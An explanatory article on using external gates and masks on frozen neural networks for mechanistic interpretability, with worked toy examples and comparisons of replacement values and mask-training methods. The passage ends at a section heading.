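# External Gates and Masks on Trained Neural Networks as an Interpretability Tool

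## What an external gate is and what it can show

An external gate is a number that a researcher attaches to one part of a trained neural network to control how much of that part's signal reaches the rest. At 1 the signal passes through unchanged, and at 0 it is blocked. The trained network's weights stay the same. Researchers close some gates, leave others open and compare the outputs to try to find out which parts of the network carry out a given function, such as matching a verb to its subject or translating a sentence. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

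### The network and its parts

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. Each neuron, the network's basic element, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer, called its activations, are the inputs to the next. To set the weights, a training algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples, computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After enough rounds the network can translate text or label images tolerably well, and nobody has written down how it does so. All the weights can be inspected, but there are millions or billions of them, and none is labeled with what it does.

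Most recent work on gates concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research site, these lists then pass through a series of "residual blocks", each made of an attention layer followed by a layer of ordinary neurons. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. It has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how strongly to draw on every other position available to it, then returns a weighted mixture of the information at those positions.

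Both kinds of layer read their input from a running total called the residual stream and add their output to it, without overwriting what came before. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore describes a transformer's output as a sum of components, leaving aside a rescaling step. It is then natural to ask what the sum would have been without one of them.

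Freezing a network means preventing the training algorithm from changing its weights, so any change in the output must come from something else.

### The gate and the mask

A unit, in what follows, is any part of a network that a researcher can gate: a weight, a neuron, an attention head, or a connection between two components. The gate g scales what the unit passes on:

output = g × unit output

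A head with g = 1 behaves as it did in training, a head with g = 0.5 contributes half its usual signal, and a head with g = 0 contributes nothing. Zero is only one possible replacement value for a closed unit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that zero suits shrinking a network, while interpretability researchers more often substitute activations from a different input. The mask is the full set of gate values, one per gated unit. A network with 96 gated heads, each either open or closed, has 2⁹⁶ possible masks, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

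In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) put one gate on each attention head of a frozen language model, just before the layer combines its heads, and adjusted only the gates. Because this adds a single number per head, they could fit a mask in minutes even for models with billions of weights.

The idea is much older than transformers. Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, attached a coefficient α to each neuron, multiplied the neuron's output by it, and defined the neuron's relevance as

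relevance = error with α = 0 − error with α = 1

The question is how much worse the network does without a given neuron. Answering it directly takes one pass through the training data for every neuron, so the method estimates the answer from how steeply the error changes when the gate value α is near 1. The method never changes the gate, which is only a mathematical device for computing this slope.

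Large weights don't reliably identify the neurons a network needs, as Mozer and Smolensky showed with a small example. They trained a network on four inputs. The first determined the answer by itself, the second and third only correlated with it, and the fourth was uninformative. The connection strengths followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83 for the first three inputs and almost zero for the fourth. Relevance, which is based on the effect of removing an input, was 5.36 for the first input and close to zero for the others. Removal therefore gave a better idea of what the network needed than the weights, which reflected the statistics of the training data.

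They wanted both to understand networks and to trim them, but these goals conflict. Their trimming procedure repeatedly removed the least relevant neuron and retrained the network. Retraining changes the weights, so the trimmed network is no longer the one in which they measured the neurons' relevance.

### What an external gate is not

Pruning for compression uses the same arithmetic to make a model smaller or faster, and it doesn't matter whether the pruned model resembles the original internally. Closing a gate doesn't save time by itself. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) had to delete half the attention heads of the language model BERT, rather than mask them, to get a speed-up of up to 17.5%.

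Some networks have built-in gates. The long short-term memory network, a 1997 architecture for sequences, computes its gates from each input, and a mixture-of-experts model computes which of its sub-networks to use. Training shapes these gates along with the rest of the network, whereas an external gate is added after training.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) masks the error signals that update the weights during training, so that chosen data changes only chosen regions of the network. Unlike an external gate, which changes how the output is computed and leaves the weights fixed, a gradient mask changes only how the weights are updated.

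Input masking hides words or pixels. It can show which information the output depends on, but not which part of the network handles that information. The formula may be the same as for gating internal parts of the network, and Mozer and Smolensky put their coefficients on input neurons as well as internal ones.

The word "gate" also has unrelated meanings in this literature. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses "gate heads" for attention heads that influence whether a model reports something. Other work uses AND and OR gates from logic to describe how units combine, and that usage matters below.

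### Sufficient and necessary

Units are sufficient for a task when they perform it with every other gated unit closed. They are necessary when closing them, with all the others open, makes the network fail the task. People often confuse the two properties, but even a very small network can show the difference.

Suppose three units contribute 0.6, 0.6 and −0.05 to an output, and the answer is right when the sum exceeds 0.5. If each unit has a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0), there are eight possible masks.

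| Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 | right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | right |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.05 | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | wrong |

Unit 1 is sufficient because the sum is 0.60 and the answer is right when both other gates are closed. It is not necessary, because closing it alone leaves 0.55 and the answer is still right. The same holds for unit 2. Closing units 1 and 2 together leaves −0.05, so the pair is necessary even though neither unit is. Someone who closed only one unit at a time and checked the answer would miss this and conclude that no unit matters.

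Unit 3 pushes the sum in the wrong direction, and closing its gate raises the sum from 1.15 to 1.20. Nam and colleagues call heads like this "interfering", heads that help with the task "facilitating", and heads whose removal makes no difference "irrelevant".

If the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1.0 and the units stay the same, closing unit 1 leaves 0.55, which is no longer enough, so unit 1 becomes necessary. It also stops being sufficient, because its 0.60 alone falls short. The same is true of unit 2. Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other.

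*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) would call units 1 and 2 an OR gate under the low bar and an AND gate under the high one. Disabling units one at a time in an intact network exposes both members of an AND but can miss both members of an OR. Restoring units one at a time in a disabled network does the opposite. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) relies on the same asymmetry. In the language models Chen and colleagues examined, OR structures typically joined backup routes for one function, while AND structures often joined routes for different functions that the task required together.

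Part of the trouble in the toy network comes from scoring the answer as right or wrong. Closing unit 1 lowers the sum from 1.15 to 0.55, a clear effect that a right-or-wrong score can hide. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploratory work.

Real transformers can resemble the low-bar case. Michel and colleagues closed the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, one at a time. Only 8 closures changed the translation score by a statistically significant amount, and half of those improved it. The other 88 heads were dispensable individually, but the model still needed most of its heads. When the researchers removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% without noticeable harm, and beyond that performance dropped sharply.

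The toy network is too simple in that its contributions are fixed. In a transformer, closing an early unit changes the input to later ones, and some of those may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that do little until another head is removed. They cite a measurement in which the compensation made up roughly 0.7 of the lost contribution, so a test that closes one unit at a time would detect only the remaining 0.3.

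A claim that a component is "sufficient" is hard to interpret without knowing which test supports it. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, tests sufficiency in the sense defined above, by setting every component to zero except the proposed circuit (the subset of parts supposed to do the job). Activation patching, which copies saved activations from one run of a network into another, is a looser test. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two and raises the score for "Prize". Copying that neuron's output from a run on "Nobel Peace" into a run on random words restores "Prize", so the neuron counts as sufficient under patching. Under a mask that closes the head's gate and leaves the neuron's open,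 the neuron never receives "Nobel", so it is not sufficient without the head.

### Finding a function or making one

All of this assumes that the gated network still tells us about the original one, and that assumption can fail. For example, the three-unit network gives a negative sum when only unit 3's gate is open, and a search for a mask that produces a negative sum would find this one. But the network gives 1.15 with all its gates open, so calling unit 3 "the circuit for negative answers" would describe the mask rather than the network. This mistake is easy to spot with three gates. A search over 2⁹⁶ masks, or one with a gate on every individual weight, has far more room to assemble a behaviour that the intact network never shows.

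In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) aimed to use masks to "reveal what the model already captures, rather than learn new tasks". They made this distinction because, in earlier work, a network trained to classify images took on new tasks when researchers trained a mask over its weights without changing their values. Choosing which weights to mask can itself teach a network something new, so freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that a mask only reveals what the network had already learned.

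As a check, Cao and colleagues trained masks both on BERT and on copies of BERT with randomly reset weights. On dependency parsing (identifying the grammatical links between words), the masks scored 86.86 on the trained model and 54.31 on the copy with a reset encoder, which here means everything between the word representations and the final classifier. This gap is decent evidence that the trained weights held something the random ones did not. The evidence is much weaker for labelling parts of speech, where the scores were 93.39 and 87.53. The reset copy kept BERT's trained word representations, which help a lot on that task. Cao and colleagues also trained a small classifier alongside each mask, so the scores don't depend on the mask alone.

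Sometimes the goal is to change the network's behaviour. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) puts gates on the heads of a frozen language model to help correct its overconfident errors. The introspection study mentioned above used binary masks to find small sets of heads in three language models, between 2.8% and 4.2% of the total. Altering the outputs of these heads made a model more or less likely to report a position in a text instead of answering "none". These results show that a few heads can control a behaviour, but the gated network's output alone can't establish whether the network uses those heads in the same way without intervention.

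## Choosing which units to gate and what a closed gate outputs

Researchers running a gating study choose which parts of the network to gate and what a closed gate passes to the rest of the network. Either choice can reverse their conclusion about whether a unit matters.

### From whole layers to single weights

The coarsest unit in common use is a layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model often used in interpretability research, has 12 blocks with one attention layer and one neuron layer each, so a mask over its layers has only 24 gates. Such a mask shows roughly how deep in the network a function sits, but little more, because closing the gate on an attention layer shuts off all 12 of its heads at once.

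Gating each head separately takes 512 gates in Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model with 16 layers of 32 heads. One head may do different jobs in different texts, and closing its gate disables all of them. Closing the gate also can't show whether the head matters because it directly raises the score of the right word or because a later head uses its output, since both effects are removed.

With one gate per neuron, a mask can select a few neurons in a layer instead of treating the whole layer as one block. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, or 36,864 in all.

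Gates on connections show where a signal goes. Closing a component changes what every later component receives from it, as Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, whereas closing one connection changes the signal for a single receiver. Gating connections requires many more gates, however. Each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The queries and keys determine which positions the head draws on, and the values determine what it copies. Each of these inputs can receive something from every earlier component. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, the 12 heads have 36 inputs, each with 144 earlier sources, which makes 5,184 connections. The whole model has 32,491 connections.

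The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,235,025 connections in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model for writing code, has about 3.88 million, and Edge Pruning trains a gate on each of them.

Single weights are finer still, and a mask over them can keep part of a head and close the rest. The encoder of the 12-layer version of BERT has about 85 million weights in 72 matrices. Each layer has six matrices, four of size 768 × 768 and two of size 768 × 3,072. A single weight is hard to interpret, though, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

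| Unit | Model | Number of gates |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | GPT-2 small | 24 |
| Attention head | Llama-3.2-1B | 512 |
| Neuron | GPT-2 small | 36,864 |
| Connection | GPT-2 small | 32,491 |
| Connection | GPT-2 XL | 2,235,025 |
| Connection | CodeLlama-13B | about 3.88 million |
| Weight | BERT-base (72 matrices) | about 85 million |

### The basis problem

Gating smaller units doesn't necessarily do a better job of isolating the parts of a network that do separate jobs. Suppose two neurons, a and b, together carry two signals. Later layers use a + b as the signal for a plural subject and a − b as the signal for past tense. On a plural sentence in the present tense, a and b are both 1, so the plural signal is 2 and the past signal is 0. Closing b's gate sets b to 0. The plural signal falls to 1 and the past signal rises to 1, so later layers receive weak evidence for the wrong tense.

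No other setting of the two gates separates the signals either. With gates g_a and g_b, each signal keeps a share (g_a + g_b)/2 of itself and picks up (g_a − g_b)/2 of the other, so any setting that weakens one signal weakens the other by the same factor. One gate on the sum of the two units' activations and another on their difference would separate the signals.

A basis is a choice of axes for describing a list of numbers, and the network's neurons are only one possible choice. The basis problem is that ordinary training doesn't force each function to line up with one neuron. A network can also represent more signals than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. In that case, even a different basis won't give each signal its own axis.

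### Gates on learned features

One response is to learn better units first and gate those. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network, trained on the recorded activations of one layer. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers call these directions features. Each feature can then have its own gate:

activation ≈ g₁ × f₁ × d₁ + g₂ × f₂ × d₂ + …

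Here d is a feature's direction and f is how strongly the feature is active on the current input. In the two-neuron example, a good dictionary would contain one direction for the plural signal and one for the past tense. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size and therefore the number of gates, which can run into the millions.

The rewriting is not exact. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) list large reconstruction errors among the method's problems, along with evidence that the features are not a uniquely correct set of units. In a masking study, leaving the unexplained remainder in place lets part of the computation bypass the gates, while dropping it changes the network before any gate closes.

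The resulting circuits can also be too large to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work by Marks and colleagues needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. The paper presents a rival method, but circuits of that size would be hard for anyone to understand.

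### Dividing up the weights

Braun and colleagues divided up the weights rather than the activations. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all of a network's weights as one long list and writes it as a sum of lists of the same length, called parameter components. The components add up to the original weights, at least approximately, and leaving one out amounts to closing a gate on it.

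Training pushes the components to sum to the original weights, to reproduce the output on any one input using only a few of them, and to be simple, meaning that each involves few layers and few directions within each layer. To find the few that matter for an input, the method estimates each component's importance from gradients, much as Mozer and Smolensky did for neurons, and then runs the network on the top-scoring components alone.

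Braun and colleagues tested this on toy networks whose true parts they already knew. One network passed five signals through two neurons. The components pointed in nearly the same directions as the true parts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), but were about 11% too short. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function. Closing half of the components barely changed the output as long as the ones for the active inputs stayed open. Some components also carried part of a second function, more often when the computation was spread over two layers.

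Since every component is as long as the whole network, 100 components for a billion-weight model would take 100 billion numbers. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used much smaller pieces, each confined to one weight matrix and defined by two short lists: what the piece reads and what it writes. They also replaced the gradient estimates with random closing. A small trained function predicts the importance of each piece on each input, as a number g between 0 and 1, and the gate m is then

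m = g + (1 − g) × r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1.

A piece with g = 1 always stays open. A piece with g = 0 gets a gate anywhere between closed and open, and training penalises any change in the output, whatever value the gate takes. A piece therefore counts as unimportant only if closing it by any amount, in combination with the other unimportant pieces, does no harm. This is a much more demanding test than checking the output under one particular mask.

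Random draws will seldom hit the most damaging combination of closed gates. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore searched for closures that harm the output as much as possible and trained the pieces to withstand them. They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is much larger than the toy networks but far smaller than the models people use. In its attention layers they found pieces with specialised jobs that span several heads. If larger models are like this, a mask over whole heads will often cut across such pieces. They acknowledge in a footnote that this assumes networks beyond toy models have such pieces at all.

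### Training a network that is easier to mask

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided much of the basis problem by training a new network in which most weights are zero. They trained a transformer similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

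They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a target average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They gated individual neurons, the channels inside attention heads, and the points where each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream. Each gate had one value for all prompts and all positions in the text, and a closed gate replaced its unit's activation with that unit's average over the training data.

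At equal performance, the circuits in the sparse model had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with a similar overall loss. The circuit for closing strings had 12 gated units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double quotation marks. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. Keeping only the circuits preserved task performance, and removing them from an otherwise intact model badly damaged that performance, so they were both sufficient and necessary in the sense used above.

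The best evidence comes from a circuit that counts nested brackets. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full, unmasked model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. If the mask had merely created the behaviour, the circuit would be unlikely to predict a failure in the unmasked model.

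The researchers analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. After finding a mask, they also fitted a scale and a shift to the model's final scores, so the circuit's performance is not due to the mask alone. They were unsure whether this fitting is justified in general. In the harder tasks, some units still served several functions.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

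The larger limitation is that a sparse model is a different network from the dense one people want to understand. It also needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation than a dense model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models. As a partial remedy, they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second task gave a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

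### What a closed gate passes on

Whatever the unit, the general formula for a gate is

value passed on = g × own value + (1 − g) × replacement value

Gating with a replacement value of zero is the simple scaling from the previous section. Zero is easy to use and needs no data. The most common alternative is the unit's average output over a dataset, which removes the variation between inputs and keeps the constant part.

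The two can give completely different results. Suppose a network answers "yes" when a unit's output plus everything else exceeds 5, and the unit outputs 5.1, 4.9, 5.2 and 4.8 on four prompts, with a mean of 5.0.

| Prompt | Unit | Everything else | Sum, gate open | Sum, replaced by zero | Sum, replaced by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 6.1 (yes) | 1.0 (no) | 6.0 (yes) |
| 2 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 3.9 (no) | −1.0 (no) | 4.0 (no) |
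| 3 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 6.0 (yes) | 0.8 (no) | 5.8 (yes) |
| 4 | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4.0 (no) | −0.8 (no) | 4.2 (no) |

Replacing the unit with zero makes the network answer "no" every time, which changes half the answers, so the unit looks necessary. Replacing it with its mean changes no answers, so the unit looks irrelevant. The results differ because the unit's output is always close to 5, and the network needs that constant but not the small variation around it. Mean replacement is the better test of which units distinguish one prompt from another. Zero replacement is also informative about what the network needs in order to run at all.

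In the string-closing circuit, the attention head's query is almost constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at a constant value, the model's loss on general text rose by 0.000026 per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, more than five times as much.

Replacing a unit's output with its mean can also cause problems. A unit that outputs 0 on three prompts and 8 on the fourth has a mean of 2, which it never outputs. If a later neuron responds to anything above 1, closing the unit's gate will activate that neuron on every prompt. The mean also depends on the dataset. Averaging over the task's own prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common, while averaging over general text, as Gao and colleagues did, mostly removes it.

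### Why an unusual value can break the network

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. "Deletion" is the loss of information the unit carried about the input, which is what a gating study is meant to measure. "Spoofing" is the insertion of false information. The replacement may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the signals from other units and produce a combination that never occurred in training. Later layers can then output nonsense even if the unit had little to do with the task.

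They illustrate the difference with a network that chooses between two labels based on one unit. If closing the unit only deleted its information, the network should give each label a probability of 0.5, and the loss would be about 0.69. If the replacement value comes from an input with the other label, the network loses the same information, but it is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

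Removing a large constant from the residual stream of a transformer can also cause unrelated damage. The network rescales the stream before each layer uses it, so the removal makes every other signal relatively larger. Some positions have a special role. Heads often attend to the start of the text when nothing else is relevant, which is why Li and Janson left the first position untouched when they replaced activations with zero.

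Setting random units to zero during training could teach the network to treat zero as "no information". Li and Janson see two drawbacks to this. The retrained network is no longer the one under study, and the training encourages it to spread each function over redundant units, which makes the network harder to analyse.

### Values from a corrupted input

A more realistic replacement is the unit's own output on a different input, which researchers can pick at random from the dataset or construct for the purpose. For example, a standard test for GPT-2 small is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The corrupted input is the same sentence with other names, so a head whose gate is closed outputs what it would have output for those names. Keeping the grammar and length the same reduces the risk of nonsensical combinations.

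Replacing a unit's activation with its value on a corrupted input requires designing a suitable corrupted input for every task, and for some tasks there may not be one. This method also leaves in place anything the two inputs share. For example, Gao and colleagues studied a task about whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so copying activations from one to the other could not reveal the part of the circuit that carries the name. They found it easier to get good scores this way than with mean activations, but the circuits were less complete.

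### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, is to replace the unit with whichever constant harms the network least. For a unit A, the optimal constant a* is the value of a that minimises

average over inputs x of loss(network's output on x with A fixed at a, original output on x)

No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss than the best constant, because a random replacement amounts to drawing a constant from some distribution, and its loss is the average over those constants. Any extra damage from using zero, the mean or a random input's activation must therefore be spoofing.

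There is no formula for a*, so researchers search for it by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) allows up to 1,000 training steps per unit and ends the search early if the loss on held-out data stops improving.

Li and Janson compared the replacement values for all 156 heads and neuron layers of GPT-2 small on the sentence-completion task with the names. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 17.7% as much as activations from random inputs. Its ranking of the components also had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from specially designed corrupted inputs, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. These results suggest that much of the importance earlier studies assigned to components came from spoofing, especially in studies that used zero.

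They then used uniform gradient sampling, a way of training gates, to find circuits with 1,000 connections. When closed connections output optimal constants, the loss was 32% lower than with activations from designed corrupted inputs, 62% lower than with the mean and 88% lower than with activations from random inputs. Such scores depend heavily on the replacement value, which is a problem for any comparison between circuits.

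The drawback is that the replacement values are now trained too. A head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers before the layer combines its heads, and a neuron layer outputs 768, so constants for all 156 components come to 18,432 trained numbers. Li and Janson accept that the method may bring out mechanisms that the network didn't previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks because they expect little redundancy, since unused mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. But the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe are redundant in this way, so the low loss of an optimally ablated circuit is weaker evidence than it first appears.

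### Noise

The remaining option is to add random noise. To study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Meng and colleagues added noise to the representation of the subject in prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. Added noise doesn't fully remove the original value, so some information about the subject still gets through.

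Li and Janson repeated the experiment with a trained constant in place of the noise. The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%, which fell to 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The constant also separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last position recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, which probably don't matter much, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

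Bian and colleagues use noise differently, to avoid designing corrupted inputs. Their method, IBCircuit, gates each head or connection with the general formula and draws the replacement value from a normal distribution, whose mean and spread come from the unit's own activations on the current batch. Training adjusts all the gates together and nothing else. It pushes the noisy network's outputs towards those of the original and penalises the gates for letting information through, so that noise replaces the activations of units the task doesn't need. The units with the highest gate values form the circuit.

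On the task with the names, IBCircuit was better than three competing methods at recovering the heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand. One of the three was ACDC, the method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, which tests connections one at a time. IBCircuit did worse than ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a date range with a later year. With gates on connections, IBCircuit beat both methods it was compared with on both tasks. It also scaled to GPT-2 XL, where it outperformed a gradient-based method when 30,000 to 70,000 of the 2,235,025 connections stayed open.

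IBCircuit can search for a circuit without corrupted inputs, but its published scores depend on them. To score each finished circuit, Bian and colleagues replaced everything outside it with activations from corrupted inputs, in which they had swapped the names or changed the starting year to end in "01".

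## Setting the gates by test, by score and by training

After choosing the units and their replacement values, a researcher decides which gates to close. The researcher can test each unit by closing its gate alone, score every unit with a derivative, or train the gates. Testing and scoring are quick, but they evaluate each unit with all the other gates open. Training takes longer but can account for combinations of units.

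### Closing one unit at a time

The most direct test is to close one gate, measure how much worse the network does, reopen the gate and move on to the next. This takes n + 1 runs over the data for n units, or 145 runs for the heads of GPT-2 small and 32,492 for its connections.

Michel and colleagues closed attention heads in a translation model that scored 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Closing a single self-attention head in the encoder never lowered the score by more than 0.53 points. Closing all but the most useful of the 16 heads in the encoder's first layer lowered it by 1.31. The decoder writes the translation, and doing the same in its last layer of attention to the source sentence lowered the score by 13.56. When they repeated the single closures on a second dataset, the effects correlated with the original ones at above 0.5, so a head's importance carries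 over to other text to some extent.

In the three-unit network from the first section, where the answer is right when the sum exceeds 0.5, closing any one unit leaves the answer unchanged. All three units therefore look useless on this test, even though the network needs at least one of units 1 and 2. Leaving each harmless closure in place while testing the next unit, as ACDC does for connections, would close unit 1 and then show that unit 2 matters. Testing in the opposite order would keep unit 1 instead.

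### Scoring units with a derivative

A derivative score, the shortcut that Mozer and Smolensky applied to neurons, replaces all these runs with one. In the toy network,

sum = 0.6 × g₁ + 0.6 × g₂ − 0.05 × g₃

so the derivative of the sum is 0.6 for g₁, 0.6 for g₂ and −0.05 for g₃. Units 1 and 2 share first place, although accuracy rated them both useless.

Michel and colleagues scored each attention head h by the derivative of the loss L:

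score(h) = average over inputs of |∂L/∂g_h|, with all gates open

By the chain rule, this equals the average of |output of h · ∂L/∂(output of h)|. Scoring every head takes one forward pass and one backward pass. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) used the same score on a model with 66 billion parameters. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) computed the score separately for each task, then closed the highest-scoring heads to see whether different tasks rely on different heads.

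The score assumes a replacement value of zero. For any other replacement value, the derivative is (output − replacement value) · ∂L/∂(output). Edge attribution patching uses this form for connections.

The derivative only estimates the effect of closing a gate, because it is the slope at g = 1 and the estimate assumes that slope stays the same down to g = 0. To see the error, suppose the toy network gives the right answer with probability σ(sum − 0.5), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability and equals 0.420 with all gates open.

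| Gates closed | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.206 | 0.248 |
| Unit 2 | 0.206 | 0.248 |
| Unit 3 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 0.412 | 0.585 |

The estimates are decent for single units, worse for the pair, and can be far worse when the network is nearly certain of its answer. If one unit contributes 8 and nothing else contributes, the loss is almost zero and almost flat, so the derivative gives an estimated rise in loss of 0.004 from closing the unit, while the actual rise is 0.97. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives the general reason. For a head that acts directly on the output, the slope is approximately proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right token, so it approaches zero as p approaches 1, however much the head contributes.

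Michel and colleagues took absolute values because positive and negative derivatives on different inputs would otherwise cancel out. As a result, the score no longer distinguishes a head that helps from one that interferes. It also reveals little about what a head does. As *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) points out, a head that focuses on a few tokens and one that spreads its attention widely can have similar scores.

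Despite these flaws, Michel and colleagues could remove up to 40% of BERT's heads without noticeable harm by taking them out in order of increasing score. Ordering the heads by the measured effect of closing each one was slower and gave worse results. Measuring the exact effect of closing one head doesn't help much when many others will be removed too.

### Turning a choice into a slope

Training looks for the mask that minimises

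loss of the gated network + λ × number of open gates

where λ is the price of keeping a gate open. Without a price, a gate on an irrelevant unit would stay wherever it started, because moving it changes nothing. It would then look the same as a gate that stays open because the task needs it. Nam and colleagues separate the two cases by training their gates under a push towards open and again under a push towards closed.

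Gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when a gate opens slightly, which is undefined for a gate that can only be 0 or 1. Every training method therefore gives each gate an adjustable real number θ, and the methods differ in how they turn θ into a gate value.

The simplest rule is the plain sigmoid gate:

g = σ(θ)

A θ of 0 gives a gate value of 0.5, 4 gives 0.982 and −4 gives 0.018. The gate never quite reaches 0 or 1, and training may not push it there. If the ideal output is 1 and a unit contributes 2, training will settle on g = 0.5, which gives exactly 1, while a fully open or fully closed gate would miss by 1. The trained gate has changed what the network computes instead of selecting a part of it. Li and Janson warn that gates trained this way tend to converge to the best magnitude instead of to fully open or fully closed. Nam and colleagues use soft gates, but they mostly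 treat the values as scores for individual heads and don't need a circuit of fully open gates.

### Gumbel-sigmoid gates and the straight-through estimator

One way to rule out halfway gates is to make every gate a random choice between open and closed, and to train the probability. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this for individual weights, using a Gumbel-sigmoid:

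noise = ln(u / (1 − u)), where u is a random number between 0 and 1

s = σ((θ + noise) / τ)

g = 1 if s > 0.5, otherwise 0

They write the noise as −ln(ln U₁ / ln U₂), which has the same distribution and uses two random numbers, U₁ and U₂. The gate is open with probability σ(θ) at any temperature τ. They start each gate with a 0.9 probability of being open (θ ≈ 2.2).

The last step has no useful slope, since a small change in s almost never changes g. The straight-through estimator gets around this by using g when it runs the network and pretending, when it computes gradients, that the gate was s. In code the gate is

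stop(g − s) + s

where "stop" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant. The value is exactly g, but the slope with respect to θ is that of s. For example, θ = 2.2, u = 0.3 and τ = 1 give s = 0.79, so the network runs with the gate fully open, and the gradient uses the slope s × (1 − s) / τ = 0.16.

The drawback is a biased gradient, as Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) point out in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*. The bias can be large. For the unit that contributes 8, closing the gate raises the loss by 0.97, but the slope of the loss with respect to the gate has a size of 0.004 in a draw that opens the gate and 4.98 in a draw that closes it. Csordás and colleagues applied four to eight different random masks within each batch of data to get better gradient estimates. In their experiments, the trained probabilities ended up near 0 or 1.

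### The hard concrete distribution

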